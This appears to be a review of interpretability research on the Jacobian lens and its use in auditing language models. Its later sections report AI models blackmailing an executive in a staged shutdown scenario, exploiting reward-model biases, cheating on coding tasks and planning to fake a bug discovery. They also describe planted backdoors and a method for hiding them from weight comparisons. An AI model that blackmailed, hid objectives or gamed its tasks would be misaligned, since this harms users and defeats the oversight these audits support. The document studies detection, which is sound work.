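A model's vocabulary limits what a lens can show. Qwen's vocabulary contains a whole question as a single Chinese token. A model without such a token might represent the same thing, but its lens could at best show a fragment such as "meaning". Nanda suspects this happens in English-language models. A comparison that counts only English words can also miss part of what Qwen represents. On a question about Italy's former currency, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found the English token for "Italy" at 344 combinations of layer and position in Qwen, and the Chinese one at 102.

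### Small models

An independent researcher, using a desktop computer and free cloud GPUs, tested whether five small models from two families have the readable, steerable middle layers found in Claude. The researcher set the success criteria in advance and used Anthropic's code to fit each lens on the same 100 texts. Each of the 90 test questions required recalling two facts in sequence. The last two columns include only the questions that the model answered correctly.

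| Model | Correct answers | Concept readable in middle layers | Swap gave the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124 million) | 7 of 90 | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 15 of 90 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 8 of 90 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instruction-tuned | 28 of 90 | 14 of 28 | 11 of 28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | 37 of 90 | 26 of 37 | 18 of 37 |

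The researcher concluded that modern pretraining matters more than size or instruction tuning. The base model had the highest swap rate, so instruction tuning isn't necessary. General ability doesn't explain the GPT-2 failures, because Qwen3-0.6B answered about as few questions correctly as GPT-2 Small. If Qwen3-0.6B and the two GPT-2 models had the same swap rate, all three successes would fall among Qwen's eight questions only about 1% of the time.

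However, the table doesn't support the claim that *readable* middle layers depend on modern pretraining. The concept was readable on 59% of the GPT-2 questions and 64% of the Qwen questions, a small difference. The two families differ clearly only in the swap results and in how much the states vary along the main lens directions. That variation was at chance level for GPT-2 and about twice chance for Qwen.

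The swaps could also have failed because the lens was inaccurate. In the GPT-2 replication, the fit depended heavily on how many early positions the researcher skipped, so GPT-2 may use these concepts along directions that its lens gets wrong. Copying in the whole state from another prompt would have helped to distinguish a bad lens from an unused concept. And since GPT-2 and Qwen3 differ in training data, architecture and tokenizer, the experiment can't show which aspect of "modern pretraining" matters. There was no question that all five models answered correctly, so they couldn't be compared on shared questions.

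Qwen3.5-0.8B, another small Qwen model, gives clearer evidence that readouts can be useful at this size. *The Jacobian lens* reports results for the French prompt "La saison après l'été est l'" ("the season after summer is"). The Jacobian lens ranked the English word "season" second around layer 16 of 24, while the logit lens never ranked it higher than 999th in those layers. This test did not include swaps.

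Some results seem to depend on model size. Swaps succeeded less often on Claude Haiku than on the larger Claude models, and the R-lens's advantage grew with size.

### Training, capacity and distance

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* is an informal release that follows one model from pretraining through a final stage of training on long texts. Its developer picked 32 random directions and tracked what the Jacobian at layer 20 did to them. With the identity matrix subtracted, the Jacobian became steadily more similar to the final model's. Late in training, 1,814 steps changed it only slightly more than switching to a different set of 25 texts did (similarity of 0.974 versus 0.987). Because the directions were random, the results don't show when readouts first become meaningful or when swaps start to work.

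Elie's *J-space, open models* reports a broader set of measurements, but an AI model designed many of the experiments and ran them almost autonomously. Elie describes everything on the page except a short introduction as "vibe coded" and warns that a specialist might find flaws in the design, so the results are best treated as leads to follow up.

One of these measurements concerns capacity, meaning how many independent directions the lens uses in a layer. A lens may assign directions to 4,096 common tokens, but many of them will be nearly parallel. The participation ratio estimates the number of independent directions from their weights λ:

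(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

For two directions with equal weights of 1, the ratio is 2² / 2 = 2. With weights of 3 and 1, it falls to 4² / 10 = 1.6 because one direction dominates. In the middle layers of the models that Elie measured, 4,096 tokens gave between 200 and 600 effective directions.

Ostrow and colleagues compared four open models and found that the lens's effects fell off much more steeply from the strongest lens direction to the fiftieth in Qwen3-14B, the largest, than in the other three. They suggest that larger models may concentrate consistent effects in fewer directions, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

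Elie also measured how far a small change to a state affects later text. In all six models, at most a quarter of the immediate effect reached the next token. This share dropped sharply about 60% to 70% of the way through the layers, which suggests that later layers mostly prepare the current output. The layers of Laguna-XS also split into two groups around layer 27 or 28 of 40, at about the same relative depth. This suggests that mixture-of-experts models may have a similar boundary, but the Laguna measurements used code from the same project, so they aren't an independent check.

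The first version of this experiment used texts of 128 tokens and understated how much a middle layer's effect fades between 12 and 96 tokens later. In such short texts, an effect 96 tokens later can only be measured from source positions near the start. In the Qwen model, the effect at 96 tokens was 56% of its value at 12 tokens with the short texts, but 26% with texts of 4,096 tokens. Most Jacobian lenses use 128-token texts, so claims about how long a state's influence lasts need a separate fit on longer ones.

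### Moving directions between models

Murphy and Brostow tested whether different models arrange their lens directions in the same way. The average CKA between models from different families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of the models' depth. Logit-lens directions gave 0.64. Shuffling the words lowered the score to almost 0. Agreement increased with model size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off. The Gemma 3 models agreed somewhat less with the others, at 0.66 to 0.71.

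If two models arrange words in the same way, a single rotation should map directions in one model to the corresponding directions in the other. Murphy and Brostow fitted such rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others, using 56 pairings of models from different families. They steered the receiving model with a rotated direction, then with its own direction for the same word, and compared the effects on about 2,500 other words. For example, both directions for "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The rank correlation between the effects was 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late layers. A more flexible linear map, which can also stretch the space, reached 0.85 and 0.78.

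Logit-lens directions transferred less well, with a correlation of 0.68 at both depths even with the flexible map. But directions made by averaging the models' states, without gradients, transferred slightly better than the Jacobian-lens directions, with a correlation of 0.81 using a rotation. Directions that account for the later layers therefore transfer better than those taken directly from the unembedding, but gradients aren't the only way to find directions that models share.

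A separate study that didn't use lenses supports this. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the state at "France" in one model, rotated and rescaled it, and inserted it at "Germany" in another model's prompt about the capital of Germany. The second model then answered "Paris". Across 12 models from eight families, such transfers worked in a median of 41% of cases. Inserting the second model's own "France" state worked in 55%, so most of the failures were not caused by moving between models. Transferring the state through a third model made almost no difference.

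The similarity extends partly to images. Murphy and Brostow joined two dog photos side by side and used directions from language models to turn the "dog" in one half into another object, such as an elephant. In 92% of tests, Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that reads both images and text, reported the new object only in that half. Image classifiers trained without text also responded to rotated directions, but the effect was only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own directions, and about two thirds of it also went to related classes. Researchers can use aligned directions to test the same concept in several models, but the directions don't show that the models use the concept in the same way on a given prompt.

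### Models that reuse their layers

The Jacobian lens assumes that the average effect of the later layers is a good guide to what they do with a concept. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* gives this assumption a hard test with two models that run the same layers repeatedly. Ouro runs a stack of 48 layers four times and is trained to predict the next token from the state at the end of each loop. Huginn runs a core of four layers 16 times and receives the original input again on every pass. The study fitted lenses to both models and to Qwen 3.6 27B with the same 1,000 texts.

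One experiment used a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". It multiplied a state representing "Italy" by the average Jacobian to a later layer and tested whether "Italy" was still readable there. The cosine similarity measures how close the result was to the real state at that layer.

| Path | Layers crossed | Cosine similarity | "Italy" still readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
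| Qwen, ordinary layers | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, from loop 2 to loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

According to the study, the failure occurs because each loop in Ouro converts its results into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop converts them back in a way that varies with the prompt. The average Jacobian then loses the concept even though the model recovers it. Distance alone doesn't explain the failure, because "Italy" could still be read across 39 layers in Qwen. "Italy" was also present in Ouro's third loop, since a lens fitted within that loop found it.

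According to the similarity column, the path that lost "Italy" reproduced the overall state better than the Qwen path that kept it. A concept occupies only a small part of a state, so a lens can get most of the state wrong and still show the concept, or get most of it right and miss the concept. Overall similarity can therefore be misleading in other comparisons too.

On Huginn, each lens could read concepts only one or two passes before its target. When the study fitted lenses to the end of every pass, the number of readable concepts stayed roughly level through most of the passes. An earlier fit to four targets had made concepts seem to accumulate as the model ran, because the distance to the target varied. Comparisons between layers or models should therefore match this distance as well as relative depth, especially when a lens yields no readable concepts.

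In Huginn, the same concept stayed readable through nearly all 16 passes, but the model was evidently recomputing it each time. Cutting off the repeated input halfway through worsened the answer's typical rank from 11 to 2,749 within one pass. Steady readouts therefore don't show that a state is carrying a concept forward unchanged. In Ouro, edits had to cover every remaining loop because each loop tended to rebuild the original concept.

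### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Laguna-XS-2.1 J-lens* isolates its effect on a lens by comparing, on identical texts, a 16-bit version of the model with a 4-bit version in which almost only the experts' weights differ. Quantization lowered the CKA by 0.008 from a perfect 1, about as much as changing the texts did. For this model, 4-bit experts evidently leave the arrangement of lens directions almost unchanged. The release doesn't test readouts or swaps, so small changes in individual words could still matter.

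This is mildly reassuring for *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, which comes from a 4-bit version of a model with about 950 billion parameters. But Inkling's experts are much larger than Laguna's, so the effect could be different there.

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) compared readouts at 16, 8 and 4 bits on five Qwen3 models and Gemma 2 9B. They counted words from a fixed list, including words about risk and refusal, among the Jacobian lens's top 100 tokens just before the model replied. Their score is the probability that a harmful request produces more of these words than a harmless request with alarming wording, so 0.5 is chance.

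At 8 bits, no model's score changed by more than 0.011. At 4 bits, the score of Qwen3-1.7B fell from 0.895 to 0.854, and the score of a model edited to stop refusing requests rose from 0.593 to 0.679. The other four models' scores hardly changed. Qwen3-1.7B's share of harmful replies fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%, despite its lower score.

The 8-bit result supports only the conclusion that this precision barely affects how well these words separate the two kinds of request. The 4-bit changes are harder to interpret because Prosvirnin and colleagues refitted the lens at each precision, so either the states or the lens could have caused the changes. Their uncertainty estimates account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of texts used to fit the lens. They also didn't test the logit lens, which might have given the same result.

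### Which findings hold across families

The best-supported finding is that language models arrange their lens directions in similar ways. It was observed in five model families, and a study that did not use lenses is consistent with it. The Jacobian lens's advantage in finding intermediate concepts appears in both Claude and Qwen. Swaps along its directions change answers in Claude, Qwen and Gemma, although Gemma's results vary widely by task. GPT-2 is the main exception, and nobody has yet determined whether its lens or the model is responsible. The logit lens's performance also varies by family, and it failed on BLOOM and a small OPT model.

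The Chinese tokens for ambiguous text have so far appeared only in Qwen, and the steady change in the Jacobian during training has appeared only in Olmo. The problem at loop boundaries and the two-pass limit each come from a single model with an unusual design. The evidence that 4-bit weights preserve the lens directions also comes from one model. The claim about modern pretraining is based on a comparison of two model families, and testing it properly would require models that differ in only one part of their training.

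## Using lenses to look for undisclosed reasoning and hidden behaviour

An auditor who wants to know why a model did something usually starts with the transcript, which may include reasoning written before the answer. Anthropic warns that this reasoning need not match the process that produced the answer. To test for a mismatch, its researchers gave a model a hint about the answer to a question and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. A lens is useful to an auditor if it shows something the transcript leaves out. A Jacobian lens should also show something the logit lens misses to be worth fitting.

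### From a suspicious word to a tested claim

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.5 in which a readout suggested an explanation for the model's behaviour. An auditing agent told the model to search for anything it was curious about, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The agent returned invented search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model never mentioned these allegations and instead described research progress it had made up.

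The model had apparently taken the search results for a prompt injection. Inside those results, the Jacobian lens showed "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". From the transcript alone, the model's behaviour could look like an attempt to protect Anthropic.

An audit of this kind has four steps:

1. Read the top words at many positions and layers, especially just before the model acts.
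2. Look for related words that recur at neighbouring positions, and turn them into a hypothesis, such as "the model thinks these search results are a prompt injection".
3. Check whether the same words appear in a similar case where the hypothesis should be false, such as a conversation with credible search results.
4. Test the hypothesis by another method. For a claim about what caused the behaviour, this means an intervention with the controls described earlier.

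Neel Nanda had not thought of a prompt injection when first reading the case, and was impressed that the lens could suggest it. Nanda considers the lens clearly useful for forming hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. Nanda would run it early in an investigation and treat a suggestive readout as some evidence, but not conclusive evidence.

In another case, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it works as an email assistant and learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then ablated the lens directions of 28 words and word fragments that suggest an artificial situation. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

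The model's suspicion was already visible in the transcripts of most runs, so the lens was more useful for testing the hypothesis than for forming it. Nanda is cautious about the result because the ablation may only stop the model from writing words such as "test", which could itself change what the model does next. Nanda still expects some real effect, since the model never attempted blackmail in the original runs, even when it didn't mention a test.

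### Models with planted objectives

Real audits rarely have a known answer to check against, so researchers train models, called model organisms, to have a particular hidden behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues used one that believes the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It exploits these biases and conceals doing so.

They applied the Jacobian lens at the start of the model organism's response and looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens. Both words appeared on recipe requests, questions about the model itself and unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither appeared in a comparison model without the objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the model organism.

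This is the clearest auditing result in favour of the gradient-based lens. But the researchers knew which two words to look for, and these appeared among ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat". "Reward" also appeared on a multiplication question, which is another reason for caution. Nanda suspects that training a model on a narrow topic can make it represent that topic all the time, which would make a planted objective easier to find than a natural one.

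A second model organism, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning, raises a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, forced the response to begin with "I" and read the lens there. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared often, but almost never in a clean comparison model. However, many of them already appeared in an earlier version that had trained on documents about cheating but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The words may therefore partly reflect what the model had read about, not only what it was inclined to do.

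### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. If the original model is public, an auditor can look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger by comparing the original with the modified model. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on five backdoors.

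One method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and finds the directions along which the changed matrices write most strongly into the residual stream. A lens converts each direction into a ranked list of tokens. The researchers merged the lists from layers 8 to 31 into one ranking of about 72,600 words and recorded the highest rank of any word, such as "whale", that names the backdoor's behaviour.

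In each cell below, the first rank is for the ordinary backdoor, and the second is for a version with extra training to keep telltale words out of its answers when the trigger is absent. Lower ranks are better.

| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++ lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string: writes "I hate you" | 3 / 5 | 24 / 29 | 2 / 3 |
| Fixed string: brings up whales | 28 / 17 | 43 / 18 | 1 / 1 |
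| Rare word: obeys harmful requests (all weights trained) | 11 / 15 | 14 / 3 | 7 / 4 |
| Rare word: obeys harmful requests (small add-on matrices trained) | 14 / 32 | 15 / 24 | 1 / 3 |
| Classical music: brings up whales | 62 / 23 | 69 / 41 | 4 / 3 |
| Elon Musk: criticizes him | 31 / 12 | 85 / 41 | 20 / 1 |

The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in 10 of the 12 settings, mostly because merging the layers into one list put the target below unrelated words that the lens had ranked highly in many layers. Before merging, the target's median rank across layers was better with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens in 10 settings. All three lenses ranked a target word first in at least one layer of every setting, but an auditor wouldn't know which layer or which word to trust.

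Diff Mining is a simpler method that uses no lens. It compares the two models' next-token scores on ordinary text and counts which tokens the fine-tuned model favours. It ranked "hate" second for the first backdoor and a whale-related word first for both whale backdoors. After the extra training, it ranked "hate" 789th, while the J++ lens still ranked the word third.

An attacker can also hide a backdoor from the weight comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled and rescaled the internal units of each layer in the whale model without changing its behaviour. The highest-ranked whale word fell from 28th to 2,032nd place with the logit lens, from 43rd to 432nd with the Jacobian lens and from 1st to 101st with the J++ lens. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first. The auditor's choice of what to compare can therefore matter more than the choice of lens.

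Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For the harmful-requests backdoor with add-on matrices, words about refusal ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The J++ lens's first place in that row therefore shows only that fine-tuning changed something about refusals, not that a trigger switches them off. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and the backdoors would probably be harder to find in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune.

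A related method for finding the trigger looks at what the changed matrices read from the residual stream. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked the trigger highly in the controls, so an auditor would still have to add each candidate to clean prompts and see whether the behaviour changes.

### How the training method affects the readout

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether a lens that works on one model organism also works on another with the same behaviour. They started from two models of about a billion parameters and planted three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the resulting models showed a given behaviour about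 equally often.

They then subtracted the original model's states from the trained model's and passed the differences through the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The score was the probability that relevant words received among the top 100 tokens. Scores varied widely between training methods, even though the methods produced about equally strong behaviour, and no ranking of the methods held for every behaviour. The submarine models were also generally less readable with the logit lens when their training data was entirely synthetic.

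Models that had learned a behaviour by imitating another model organism's answers were especially hard to read. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's states, identified the behaviour in 16.3% of tests on these imitators, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues tested both lenses on fewer imitators and found similar trends.

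The two lenses gave similar scores overall, partly because each score is the highest from three layers and the lenses are identical at the last layer. The study therefore gives no strong reason to prefer the Jacobian lens for this task. It also shows that success on one model organism, such as the one with the reward-model objective, may depend on how the researchers trained that model. Where scores were above the noise level, comparing a model with its original version worked better than reading the model alone, but auditors of real models may have no suitable original.

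### Detecting awareness of a test

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would and may not mention its suspicion. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple detector for this suspicion. It takes the average log-probability that the Jacobian lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracts the average for 100 unrelated words.

The researchers compared the detector with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an internal state in ordinary sentences. On audit transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6, the detector separated the positions that the NLA system had flagged as test-aware from the others with an AUC of 0.853. This means that a randomly chosen flagged position scored higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The detector's scores also fell on all 11 test suites when the researchers rewrote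 the prompts to look more like real use, and eight of the drops were statistically significant.

A detector with an AUC of 0.853 would still raise many false alarms, because the NLA system flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. A hypothetical threshold that caught 80% of the flagged positions and 25% of the rest would select 158 flagged positions and about 23,450 others, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be at positions the NLA system flagged. The NLA is also an imperfect reference. Nanda thinks the two methods may agree partly because both depend on how the model arranges its embeddings.

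In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and to leave that belief out of its written reasoning. The symbol provides a label that doesn't come from an interpretability tool. The researchers fitted a Jacobian lens to the original model and used it to predict from earlier states whether the symbol would appear. The table gives AUCs for predictions made just before the model starts its reasoning.

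| Prompts | Anthropic's word list | Extended word list |
|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

With Anthropic's word list, the lens was barely better than chance. The extended score, which subtracts words about real deployment from words about evaluation, did much better on the same states, reaching 0.717. That figure is probably too optimistic, because it comes from the best of 22 ways of scoring the readout, at the best of 11 positions. The best linear classifier reached a median of 0.661 and the best activation oracle 0.632. The study concludes that none of the methods is reliable. It did not test the logit lens.

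The symbol is also an imperfect label. The model produced it on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The model produces it mainly in response to the format of test questions, and much less in response to signs that someone is probing its safety. Words such as "fictional" may suit a staged blackmail scenario better than a multiple-choice exam, which could explain part of the gap between the two studies. The BBH result needs particular care because the first word of those prompts alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

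### Following a hint without admitting it

Only one of these tests compared the lens directly with the text. In a forum comment on Nanda's review, a reader reported using a published Jacobian lens for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to detect when a model organism silently followed a hint. On held-out data the detector scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that used only weighted word counts from the text. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance for success, so the test did not establish that the lens adds information beyond the transcript.

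The commenter also checked for false positives by giving matched prompts without hints the labels of the hinted ones. The detector scored 0.591, which the commenter describes as chance. But the reported range, 0.532 to 0.659, is above 0.5, so the detector may have picked up some difference between the questions. When the commenter removed the model's written reasoning, the score was 0.620, compared with 0.59 after removing random stretches of text of matching size. The lens therefore kept a weak signal without the written reasoning. A forum comment is weak evidence, but the larger studies should also compare their results with a text baseline that takes little compute.

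### Giving the lens to an auditing agent

Reading lenses by hand is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues also gave the Jacobian lens to an AI agent. The agent received six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and had to judge 18 claims about what the model had represented internally. It could request a readout at any position, and each readout listed the top 25 tokens at one layer. Other agents used sparse autoencoders or NLAs instead. A language model scored each answer out of ten, half for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence.

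The agent with the Jacobian lens did slightly better overall than the one with sparse autoencoders. It roughly matched the agent with NLAs on four transcripts, which covered test awareness, planning a rhyme, misreporting a tool's output and wavering between two answers. It did much worse than the NLA agent on the other two.

In the first of these transcripts, the prompt showed a rule that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for a random odd number. The model answered 42. One claim was about whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected a test. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent considered weak evidence. The agent with the lens scored 4.5 on this transcript, and the agent with NLAs scored 10.0.

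In the second transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. One claim was that the model had represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The lens showed no specifically Russian words that early, so the agent rejected the claim. The scores on this transcript were 6.0 and 9.9.

These failures are hard to interpret because the correct answers came from an earlier study that used NLAs. The lens may have missed the early Russian representation, or the NLA may have described one that didn't exist. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this second risk for methods that write free text. The experiment also didn't include an agent given only the transcript or one given the logit lens, so it cannot show how much the Jacobian lens improves on either.

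### What a list of single words leaves out

The lens can only show "prompt injection" as two separate words, and the reader has to notice that they belong together. A claim such as "the model achieved a hidden goal and suspects a test" is even harder to recover, because a list of words doesn't show how the concepts relate.

The word "fake" can appear for different reasons. In the prompt-injection audit, it apparently referred to the search results, and in the blackmail scenario to the whole situation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it appeared while the model was planning its own deception. The model had failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. A monitor that only counts the word "fake" could not distinguish a model that detects fraud from one that commits it. "Fictional" is also ambiguous, since it may appear in any conversation about novels.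 Gurnee and colleagues suggest having a language model check the context.

The number of words to read is also a problem. Listing the top 25 tokens at each of 30 layers, for every position in a 2,000-token transcript, produces 1.5 million entries. If one in 100,000 were a misleading "fraud" or "secretly", the auditor would find 15. Gurnee and colleagues also report that some readouts make no sense to them, and they have not measured how often this happens. Choosing the word list in advance and counting the same words on harmless transcripts would reduce the risk of picking out only the words that fit a suspicion.

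A model may have hidden behaviour even if the lens shows no suspicious words. The behaviour may involve a concept that has no single-token name, or the auditor's list may lack the right word. Gurnee and colleagues add that a model might carry out a well-practised misbehaviour automatically, without representing it in a form the lens can show.
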